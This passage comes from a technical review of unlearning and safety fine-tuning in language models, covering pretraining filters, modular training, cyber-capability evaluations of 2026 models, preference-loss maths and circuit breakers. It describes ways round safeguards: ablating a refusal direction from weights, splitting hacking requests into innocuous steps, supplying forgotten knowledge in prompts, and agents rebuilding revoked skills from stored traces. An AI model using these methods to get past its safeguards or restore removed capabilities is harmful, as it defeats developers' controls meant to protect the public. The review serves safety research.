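The other test removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The relearning test also used this model. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with RMU, a weak filter that removed only biology articles, and a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The compute penalty in the table is the share of training that an ordinary model could skip and still predict that kind of text as well as the tested model. A negative figure means the method did better than ordinary training. The last column shows how many fine-tuning steps the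 model needed to predict biology text as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Penalty, general text | Penalty, related sciences | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | not reported | not reported | 50 |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 325 |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 350 |

Filtering improves performance on general text because it replaces the removed articles with more general text. Selective gradient masking was as hard to reverse as the strict filter and did less harm to the model's knowledge of related sciences. But its advantage over the weak filter was small, and mostly disappeared when Shilov and colleagues compared models with equal general performance.

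One training run could in principle produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. The standard settings don't allow this, because the model learned biology badly even before deletion of the reserved part, with a compute penalty of 85%. With looser masks, the penalty was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it, slightly less than the 95% from filtering.

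### A larger test with separate modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) developed the two-model idea further and tested it on models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, gives every feed-forward layer a small module for each restricted subject. Training on text about a restricted subject always updates that subject's modules, but updates the shared part of the network only some of the time. An operator can later run the model with any combination of modules.

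In the main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters learned from 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Roland and colleagues report that GRAM kept and removed the subjects about as well as data filtering, which would need a separate training run for each of the five versions of the model. When they fine-tuned the reduced models on about half a million tokens from a removed subject, the subject was harder to recover with GRAM than with unlearning after training. Like filtering, GRAM removed subjects more effectively as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

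Lisp is the clearest example of a skill in these pretraining experiments. But the general training data included code in many other languages, so the aim was to remove only Lisp and leave other programming ability intact. Roland and colleagues judged success by how well a model predicted Lisp files, not by whether it could write a working Lisp program. A model that can program in other languages might still write a fair amount of Lisp if the user pasted a manual into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues note that researchers have already shown data filtering to be vulnerable to this kind of attack, and they expect the same of their method.

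### What limits these methods

The models used so far are small. Selective gradient masking was tested on models of up to 254 million parameters, and the largest GRAM model has 5 billion, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The trends with size are encouraging, but they are based on losses on text. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too weak to test for dangerous abilities.

A second obstacle is the compute needed to remove a skill after pretraining. Filtering, routing and modules all require the developer to choose the unwanted skills before pretraining starts. If a dangerous skill comes to light later, the developer has to either pretrain again or distil the model, which may take a large fraction of the compute used for pretraining. UNDO is therefore attractive mainly to developers who already planned to distil the model.

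The targets were also unusually easy to separate. English and Korean have different scripts and share few words, and a program can tell addition from multiplication by looking for a symbol. Hacking can't be separated this way, because it depends on programming and reasoning that appear throughout the text a useful model has to learn from. A model might also work out multiplication from addition, or learn a skill that no document teaches directly, in which case a filter would have no documents to remove.

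## Removing a skill while keeping the abilities it is built from

A model that has lost multiplication but kept addition can still work out 7 × 8 if it reasons in steps, adding up eight 7s one at a time (7, 14, 21, 28, 35, 42, 49, 56). It therefore fails a test that requires an immediate answer but passes one where it can write out its working.

Judged against an oracle model, the removal is complete, even though the unlearned model can still multiply by adding. An oracle that had only ever learned to add could find 56 in the same way, so the unlearned model has no advantage over one that never learned multiplication. The models from which Lee and colleagues removed multiplication were probably too small to do this reliably.

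Multiplication is a small example of a composite skill, which consists largely of general abilities used together. Hacking is a larger example that uses programming, reasoning and knowledge of how computers behave. A developer who wants to remove hacking usually wants to keep all of these.

How well the detour works depends on its length. If the model gets each addition right with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, then the chance that $n$ additions in a row are all right is

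$$P(\text{right answer}) = p^n.$$

With $p=0.99$, the seven additions for 7 × 8 all succeed about 93% of the time. Finding 347 × 892 by repeatedly adding 347 takes 891 additions, and the chance of completing them without a mistake is about 1 in 8,000. The model can instead double 347 nine times, which gives 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 copies of it, and then add the seven results that make 892 copies (those for 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 256 and 512). This takes 15 additions and succeeds about 86% of the time. This method also uses only addition, but the model has to know it, discover it or read it in the prompt.

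### What to take away

A developer can try to remove a component that only the composite skill uses, the model's tendency to combine components, or access to the combined skill. These approaches have very different drawbacks.

In arithmetic, the times table is specific to multiplication, so a model can lose it and still add as well as before. For hacking, the nearest equivalent is detailed knowledge of known attacks, which is most of what WMDP-Cyber tests. Removing such an ingredient should do little damage to other abilities if it really is specific to the skill, but this is hard to know in advance, since even coding and mathematics seem to share neurons. The removal may also do little to weaken the skill itself, because the model has lost only one piece and can work around the gap or get the piece from somewhere else.

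Removing the habit of combining abilities would have a wider effect. A model that never broke a problem into parts could not multiply by adding, however good its addition was. It also could not do long division, debug a program or plan a journey with two changes of train, because all of these require it to carry an intermediate result forward, check it and go on. The developer could instead train the model to stop combining abilities only when the subject is hacking. This would do much less damage to other skills, but it would change the model's disposition and leave the hacking skill in place. A user could still get help with hacking by writing the plan and asking for one harmless-looking step at a time, because the user would then be doing the combining.

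Blocking access to a skill with a gate does not damage the model's other abilities. However, the gate also blocks some harmless requests that look like forbidden ones, and the operator has to keep the weights private and the detector working for as long as the model is in use.

### The argument from composition

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez et al., 2025) argues that skills built from useful abilities limit what unlearning can do for safety. Much of the knowledge relevant to cyberattacks or to biological and chemical weapons also has good uses, and a model may combine individually harmless pieces of information into something harmful. Removing those pieces would also damage their good uses.

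Every ability that hacking requires, including the ability to combine the others, is also needed for something in the retain set, so the retain loss preserves it. If the forget loss damages any of these abilities, the model gets worse at work it was meant to keep doing, but if they all stay intact, the model still has everything it needs to rebuild the skill. The difficulty also grows as models improve, because a model that reasons well can discover the doubling method by itself, while a weaker one has to read it somewhere.

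Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, add that a user can supply the forgotten knowledge in the prompt. Language models can use information that is new to them, so the model then acts as if it had never forgotten it. For multiplication, one sentence is enough: "a × b means b copies of a added together." Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning would not control what a model does in use, and that developers will also need to filter content. Their argument is strongest for knowledge that fits in a prompt.

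An agent can find what it needs to rebuild a removed skill without help from the user. *OBLIVION* tests whether an agent can rebuild a revoked skill, such as a helper program or a tool description, from traces left in its files and notes. The agent has only basic tools for reading files, searching its memory and writing new files. Of the benchmark's 160 cases, 88 are attempts to rebuild a skill. An attempt succeeds only if it has an observable effect, such as saving a working helper or registering a tool again. Reading about or describing the old skill doesn't count.

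With no defence, all 88 attempts to rebuild a removed skill succeeded. Each case specifies in advance which traces remain and how they lead back to the skill, so this result shows that rebuilding is possible but gives little indication of how often an agent would do it in ordinary use. The agent needs the basic tools for all its work, so the defence leaves them in place and acts on the traces and how the agent combines them. One program searches six kinds of storage and deletes what it finds. Another labels any material that comes from a revoked skill and keeps the label on summaries and edited copies. The agent can still read old records, but this program intervenes when labelled material is about to become permanent or usable.

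This lowered the number of successful attempts from 88 to 10, and the agent still passed all 64 ordinary tasks. Of 30 separate attempts modelled on published attacks, 6 succeeded. Task Shield, a rival defence that checks whether each action serves the user's goal, stopped all 88 attempts in the main benchmark, but the agent then failed all 64 ordinary tasks. On 128 harmless tasks that resemble restoring a skill, such as making a new helper, the pass rate was 84.4% without a defence, 74.2% with the first defence, and 18.8% with a more aggressive version of it.

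The fall to 10 probably overstates how well the defence works. The defence blocked an action in 13 of the 160 cases (8.1%) and only logged it in another 73 (45.6%), yet 78 attempts failed. Under an earlier set of rules, which blocked 13 cases and logged 9, exactly 22 attempts failed. The scoring therefore seems to count a logged attempt as a failed one, although logging lets the action go ahead. The researchers say that logged decisions are not evidence of what the defence would enforce in real use.

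### What may still be separable

The argument from composition depends on the claim that a model can perform a skill if it has all the component abilities and can combine them. This is often false for people. Someone can know how every chess piece moves and reason well, yet still lose to ordinary club players.

The club player has seen thousands of positions, so she looks at only two or three moves in each, whereas the beginner would have to search through dozens. Similarly, a language model that has read many worked examples could assign higher probabilities to good next steps. In principle, unlearning could lower those probabilities without removing the model's knowledge of the rules. Long procedures are another possible target, because a small loss of reliability at each step becomes a large loss over the whole procedure, as in the 891 additions. A third is rare details that a model can't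 derive by reasoning, such as how a particular obsolete program arranges its files.

Some missing parts of a skill are easier to restore with a prompt than others. A rare detail is the easiest to put back, especially for an agent that can search the web. Practice is much harder to supply, although a long prompt can include a manual and many examples.

Unlearning might make a model slow and unreliable at hacking without making it unable to hack. A method that multiplies two numbers correctly once in 8,000 attempts is useless for homework. But the same success rate at hacking may be enough for someone who can run the model 8,000 times and recognise a success, and successful attacks on software are often easy to recognise.

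If practice and long procedures can be separated, two models with similar general abilities could differ greatly in a composite skill. Anthropic's 2026 models are the best public material for studying this, although none of them is a controlled experiment.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced that it would limit access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its cyber capabilities. Anthropic wanted to try new safeguards on less capable models first, and Opus 4.7 was the first of these. The company said that during training it had "experimented" with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, which means lowering them more than other capabilities. This is the aim of unlearning a composite skill. Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, wrote that Anthropic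 claimed to have used "new techniques", which is firmer than the company's own statement, since an experiment may have no effect.

The system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each model, gives scores on three tests, which Mowshowitz summarises. Cybench consists of security puzzles. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a description. In the Firefox test, the model gets a list of crashes in an old version of the browser and has to turn one into a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to make software do something it should not.

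| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| CyberGym | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Firefox, complete exploit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |
| Firefox, partial success | 22.8% | 45.2% | not reported |

Cybench is little help in comparing the two Opus models, because both were already close to the maximum score. The CyberGym score fell by a point. Complete Firefox exploits were too rare in either model to compare, but partial successes nearly doubled, which suggests that hacking skill improved from one model to the next.

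None of these differences isolates the effect of the attempt to reduce cyber skills, which only a comparison with an untreated twin of Opus 4.7 could show. If $S$ is a score, then

$$S_{4.7}-S_{4.6}=(S_{4.7}-S_{\text{twin}})+(S_{\text{twin}}-S_{4.6}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the attempt, and the second is the progress that the new model would have made anyway. Only their sum is known, and on CyberGym it is −1. If the twin would have gained five points over Opus 4.6, the attempt lowered the score by six points. If the twin would have gained nothing, the attempt lowered it by one, which is small enough to be chance. On partial success with Firefox the sum is +22.4, which is also compatible with a large reduction if the twin would have improved by much more.

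Some indirect evidence suggests that the second bracket is positive. Anthropic reports clear gains in software engineering, and Mowshowitz notes that the model's general capability was almost exactly on the trend of earlier Claude models. Hacking depends on programming, so one would expect CyberGym scores to rise too, but they did not. However, the Firefox result suggests the opposite, and two tests are too few to settle the question.

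Anthropic could do better than outsiders here. For example, if the attempt to remove the skill came late in training, Anthropic could go back to a copy of the model saved just before the attempt and continue training without it. Several such runs would be best, because even runs with the same recipe differ by chance.

### Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (2026) states that the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill it has at them probably comes from general improvement. On many tests of other abilities, Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

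The next table compares these two models with Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model. OSS-Fuzz here means Anthropic's test in which a model looks for unknown flaws in 228 open-source projects and tries to exploit them. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and each model made 410 attempts. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with many dependent stages. Anthropic ran all these tests with its safeguards off.

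| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, found a flaw | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The 61.5% figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). The July card gives 38.5% for what appears to be the same result. The two figures add up to 100%, so 38.5% is probably the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 found nothing.

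These scores support the argument from composition. Opus 5 completed six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 for this work. A developer who leaves hacking practice out of training can't assume that the model won't gain the skill as it gets better at programming and reasoning.

The comparison with Mythos 5 seems to support the reply. Opus 5 finds flaws about as often but completes far fewer exploits, and building an exploit is the longer procedure. On ExploitGym, another exploit test, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as approaching Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit on attempts, but doesn't make that claim for the six-hour limit it also tried. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* presents the gap as the intended result of Anthropic avoiding training on offensive tasks. The system card reports only that there was no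 deliberate cyber training, and doesn't attribute the gap to this.

A small difference in general reliability could also explain the whole gap, even if Opus 5 isn't missing a separate exploit-building skill. Suppose a complete Firefox exploit takes ten equally difficult steps. A model that gets each step right 94% of the time would finish about 54% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about 90%. These are close to the actual scores of 52.4% and 88.4%. Real exploits don't have ten equal steps, but the example shows that a large gap in a composite skill can result from a small gap in the abilities it is built from. The two models may also differ in size, data and much else besides cyber training.

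The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did not find the same gap when it tried an earlier version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks. It judged the model about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 took over the first network, a simulated company, in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with some basic defences, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. It did not complete the third, an industrial control system, but got further on average than Mythos 5. The institute builds these networks around common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords, so attacking them probably involves less work on new exploits than Anthropic's tests do. If so, the gap is in a fairly narrow hacking skill, and a model can attack a weakly defended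 network without that skill.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic took the remaining option, blocking access, with a model it released in June 2026 under two names. Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5 is for everyone else. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity.

The cyber gate first screens all traffic with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations. When the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the gate blocks or allows the request based on both results. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees which model answered. In the ExploitBench test, the gate flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300.

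Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and publishes no separate cyber scores for it. A user's chance of getting a complete Firefox exploit should therefore fall from 88.4% to about 8.8%, while programming stays as good as before wherever the gate doesn't trigger. That would be an excellent unlearning result by the standards of this field, but it holds only while the gate keeps detecting the requests. Anthropic describes getting past the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

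The fallback model, Opus 4.8, also keeps some of the skill. By Anthropic's own figures, it completed 22 Firefox exploits in 250 attempts and reproduced 78.1% of the flaws in CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5, though *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) says it lacks the reasoning abilities to complete the high-risk requests.

A gate can distinguish between similar tasks more finely than any of the unlearning methods so far, and the operator can adjust it after release. Opus 5 has much the same cyber gate as Fable 5, but it lets users look for flaws in source code, which programmers do to make their own software safer. It still blocks the search for flaws in compiled programs, which is more often a step towards an attack. The two tasks probably depend on much of the same skill, so it is hard to see how a developer could remove one from the weights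 and keep the other. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected the safeguards on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Customers who do security work can apply to have some of the blocks lifted.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes the same arrangement for these successor models, released in September. In both generations, anyone who stole the general release and ran it without the gate would have the restricted model.

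## How safety fine-tuning differs from unlearning

Unlike gates, which leave the weights unchanged, safety fine-tuning trains a model further to refuse harmful requests or prefer harmless answers. It resembles unlearning because both start from an already trained model and make harmful answers less likely. Their training differs mainly in how much each example specifies.

Supervised refusal training uses examples of the reply the model should give. An example might pair a request for a password-stealing program with "I can't help with that", and training raises the probability of that refusal. The data need not contain the program. Preference training uses two replies to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Unlearning can use the harmful reply alone, lowering its probability without specifying what the model should write instead.

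### From DPO to NPO

The best-known kind of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices as a score. The language model then trains to write replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of its earlier self. DPO, the preference training that had no effect on coding in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, does without the reward model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the ideal result of RLHF is a model $\pi^*$ with

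$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

Here $y$ is a reply to the prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sign $\propto$ means that the two sides are proportional, and a constant that depends only on the prompt makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+C(x).$$

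The term $C(x)$ comes from that constant and is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two replies. The language model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the reward, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains on the comparisons directly, with no reinforcement learning. Let $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the probability of a reply under $\pi_\theta$, the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model. In this notation, the DPO loss given in *Negative Preference Optimization* is

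$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

A forget set contains only rejected replies. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) therefore deletes the term for $y_w$ and doubles the scale:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log\rho(y)\big)\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+\rho(y)^{\beta}\big)\big].$$

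As the probability of the unwanted reply falls, $\rho(y)$ approaches zero and so does the loss. Gradient ascent has no such floor. Each NPO update is a gradient ascent update multiplied by

$$W=\frac{2\,\rho(y)^\beta}{\rho(y)^\beta+1}.$$

With $\beta=1$, this weight is 1 at the start, about 0.18 when the reply's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and about 0.02 when it has fallen to a hundredth. So training almost stops acting on replies whose probability has already fallen far. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. "Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" proves that, in a simplified model, gradient ascent moves the model's parameters a distance proportional to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number.

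On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, a model trained using NPO with a retain term could forget 10% of the authors and keep most of its general performance. A statistical test found no significant difference between its answers and those of a retrained model. The test did find a significant difference for the other methods tried, including DPO.

Results on hazardous knowledge have been worse. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to Zephyr-7B. NPO lowered its MMLU score from 58% to 44%, while RMU lowered it only to 55%. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports a similar fall with NPO, from 58.5% to 43.7%, about as bad as with gradient difference. It argues that NPO's loss grows without limit as the unwanted reply becomes very improbable, but the formula above contradicts this. More convincingly, it also argues that training can shrink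 $\rho(y)$ by making unrelated tokens very probable, which damages the model without removing anything.

### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so lowering one of them has to raise others. Suppose a model has only four replies to a harmful request, each with its own adjustable score $z_i$ and the probability $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. One step of gradient ascent against the harmful answer, with step size $\eta$, changes the probability of every other reply to

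$$p_i'\propto p_i\,e^{\eta p_i}.$$

A reply's probability grows by a larger factor the higher it already is. The table shows the result of one large step ($\eta=2$) under each kind of training. NPO's first step is the same as a gradient ascent step. In the DPO column, the refusal is the preferred reply and the harmful answer is the rejected one.

| Reply | Before | Supervised refusal | DPO | NPO |
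|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 60% | 18% | 28% | 31% |
| Same answer, reworded | 25% | 15% | 32% | 48% |
| Refusal | 10% | 62% | 34% | 14% |
| Nonsense | 5% | 5% | 6% | 6% |

NPO nearly halves the probability of the harmful answer, but about four-fifths of the lost probability goes to a reworded version that is just as harmful. Supervised training makes the refusal the most likely reply and lowers the probability of both harmful answers, even though neither appears in its training data.

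Li, Wang and colleagues use "the squeezing effect", a term from earlier work on fine-tuning, for this shift of probability towards replies that were already likely. In one TOFU example, the original model answered that an invented author typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the probability of that wording had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." Early in training, the probabilities of other likely answers rose under both gradient ascent and NPO. Gradient ascent eventually ruined the model, whereas under NPO the reworded answers stayed probable.

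Their remedy is to add the model's own most likely answers to the forget set. On Zephyr-7B, this kept the MMLU score at 54% and brought accuracy on the cybersecurity and biology questions close to chance. For a skill such as programming, though, the likely alternatives to one program are the other programs that solve the same problem, and there may be far too many to collect.

DPO's training data includes a preferred reply, but the loss rewards only making that reply more likely relative to the rejected one. If the probability of a preferred refusal falls from 10% to 5% while that of the rejected harmful answer falls from 60% to 1%, the loss improves even though the refusal has become half as likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) attributes such cases to training that keeps pushing down the probability of rejected replies that are already very unlikely.

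Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the lost probability can even go to a reply with the opposite meaning. They trained small models on a single prompt containing a statement, to answer "No" rather than "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

In their explanation, a model scores each word by comparing its final activations with a list of numbers for that word. Training moves the activations in the direction found by subtracting the list for "Never" from the list for "No". The subtraction removes much of what the two lists share, including part of what makes both words negative, so the result can point towards "Yes".

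Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing training pairs whose preferred and rejected replies had very similar activations prevented most of this drop, and worked better than adding supervised training on the preferred replies.

A model trained to give a particular replacement answer may use it too widely. In the TOFU experiments, models that had learned to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten authors tended to give the same answer to common-sense questions. A safety-trained model that refuses harmless requests has the same problem.

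### Unlearning as a cheap substitute for RLHF

In October 2023, Yao and colleagues proposed unlearning as an alternative to RLHF for developers with little money. Harmful replies cost little to collect because users report them and testers can provoke them, whereas good replies usually need a paid writer. Yao and colleagues argued that these developers should first stop the harmful replies, even if the model answers with nonsense instead, because one harmful reply can destroy a user's trust.

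The comparison used OPT-1.3B, with 200 harmful prompts from the training data and 200 new ones, and a moderation program to judge the replies. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the replies to the training prompts, and a very low value means the model repeats itself. All three unlearning methods in the table included a retain term.

| Method | Harmful, training prompts | Harmful, new prompts | Diversity |
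|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47% | 53% | 0.787 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 38% | 0.801 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.118 |
| Gradient ascent, irrelevant replies | 6% | 7% | 0.832 |
| Gradient ascent, fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.864 |

Unlearning took about 2% as long as RLHF on the same processor. Yao and colleagues conclude that it achieved better alignment than RLHF, but with plain gradient ascent this was mostly because the model returned blank space and nonsense, which the moderation program classifies as harmless. Training the model to give irrelevant but grammatical replies made its output readable. Its rate of harmful output was then about the same as under RLHF, and the difference between 7% and 7.5% on the new prompts is a single prompt.

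The best combination of low harm and readable output came from training the model to reply "I can't assist it." to every harmful prompt. This version trains the model on a desired answer, as refusal training does, instead of relying on negative examples alone. The result also suggests that adding gradient ascent to refusal training can help, although the study has no version with the fixed refusal alone. The RLHF run used mostly default settings on a very small model, so the comparison provides little evidence of how RLHF performs when a large company tunes it carefully.

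### What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

Several studies have looked inside the network for the skills that a refusing model keeps. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied artificial tasks with known procedures. Fine-tuning rarely altered the model's existing abilities. It usually added a "wrapper", a small change on top of an ability that made the ability look different or absent. When the researchers trained the model further on a task where the hidden ability was useful, the ability came back within a few steps. They warn that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on a task that seems unrelated to safety.

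*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) provides evidence from real language by studying how DPO reduces toxic output. According to Atil and colleagues, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxicity from the model's final activations, then looked for feed-forward neurons whose output patterns pointed in the direction the classifier had learned. Subtracting these patterns made the output less toxic, but DPO left them largely unchanged. Instead, it made many small changes across the network, which together shifted the activations so that they bypassed the toxic neurons.

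Refusal itself may depend on something quite simple. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a study of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions, averaged them over harmless ones, and subtracted. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the resulting direction, scaled to length one, then

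$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}-(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{r}$$

removes it from the activations $\mathbf{a}$ and leaves the rest as they were. With the direction removed throughout the network, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless ones. Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them, and needs no harmful answers to do it.

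Later work supports the general picture but not the idea of a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports several independent directions that control refusal. Atil and colleagues found that the direction linked to toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B changes from layer to layer and draws on many of the numbers in each activation list, so they doubt that changing a few neurons would be enough. They also cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues that compared models before and after post-training, the stage that includes safety fine-tuning. Du and colleagues found that the places where the models stored facts hardly moved, while the directions for refusal changed a great deal.

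Atil and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training complement each other: safety fine-tuning reduces the toxic behaviour, and unlearning weakens what produces it. That is a reasonable aim, but an unlearning loss doesn't guarantee it. In distillation experiments by Lee and colleagues, a model imitated an oracle almost perfectly but still relearned Korean quickly, which suggests that unlearning, like safety fine-tuning, can suppress a capability without removing it.

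### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers fall between safety fine-tuning and unlearning. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) introduced them as a defence against prompts that get past refusal training. Refusal training affects whether the model answers or declines, so an attacker who gets it to start answering can often obtain the rest of the answer. A circuit breaker acts on the model's activations while it is writing the harmful answer.

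The training uses a set of harmful conversations and a retain set of ordinary ones, which can include refusals. For a harmful text $x$, let $h(x)$ be the activations of the original model at a chosen layer and $h'(x)$ those of the model in training. The forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{h(x)\cdot h'(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h'(x)\rVert}\right).$$

The fraction measures how closely the directions of the two lists of activations match. It is 1 if nothing has changed and 0 if they are at right angles, at which point training stops pushing them further apart. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to the original ones. RMU has nearly the same structure, except that it pushes the activations on all hazardous text towards one random vector, while a circuit breaker only has to turn them away from their original direction.

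Circuit breaking takes the form of unlearning but serves the purpose of safety fine-tuning. Its forget set consists of harmful replies, and training specifies no replacement for them, so a model that starts to give one often breaks off into nonsense. But Zou and colleagues judged the method mainly by whether attackers could still get harmful replies, rather than by whether the model had lost the underlying knowledge. In tests on two open models, it cut the rate of harmful replies by about 90%, averaged over many kinds of attack, with little effect on general ability.

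Later assessments found it weaker than these results suggested. Attackers got past it by altering the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, or by spreading a harmful request over several turns of conversation. It still makes many automated attacks harder, which helps when the model is behind a controlled service. When the weights are public, it has the same weakness as any change that leaves the skill in place.

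### Whether the difference is only one of name

One could argue that unlearning is just safety fine-tuning with a more ambitious name. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that unlearning, DPO and some reinforcement learning methods all use updates that lower the probability of selected text. NPO is DPO with one term removed. The most successful version of unlearning in Yao and colleagues' experiments also trains refusals, as does Safe Unlearning, a later method that lowers the probability of harmful answers while raising that of refusals.

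Safety fine-tuning and unlearning can be equally shallow. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, cite work in which a handful of fine-tuning steps undid safety training, and other work in which fine-tuning on a few examples, some unrelated to the target, brought back unlearned knowledge. One of the latter studies, *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* by Łucki and colleagues, also recovered most of the hazardous knowledge from an RMU model by removing particular directions from its activations. Arditi and colleagues used much the same operation to switch off refusal.

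The opposing argument is that safety fine-tuning and unlearning have different criteria for success. Suppose one model refuses every request for a password-stealing program but could still write one, while another agrees to write it but has lost the skill and returns a program that doesn't run. The first model would pass a test of refusals and fail a test of whether the skill is gone, and the second would get the opposite results.

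Developers also have different goals for safety fine-tuning and unlearning. An operator can lift a fine-tuned refusal for a trusted customer but cannot restore a skill that unlearning has removed.

The sceptical view that unlearning only hides an ability seems mostly right for methods that fine-tune a finished model. For these methods, "unlearning" names the developer's goal, and only a relearning test can show whether the training achieved more than a refusal would have. The sceptical view is wrong about methods such as filtering the pretraining data or distilling into a fresh network. In the best experiments with these methods, the skill was about as hard to acquire as for a model that never had it, so there was little sign of a hidden ability.

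Safety fine-tuning and unlearning differ less when the target is a behaviour. A developer who wants a model to stop agreeing with mistaken users also wants it to correct them, so some training examples have to show the correction. Tang and Khanna found that NPO, which uses no examples of the desired behaviour, left much of the deception in their models. Training towards honest answers removed far more, but ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive replies could restore most of what it had removed. To tell whether the honesty training had only suppressed the deception, one would need to run the same fine-tuning on a model that had never been deceptive.

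## Unlearning toxic language

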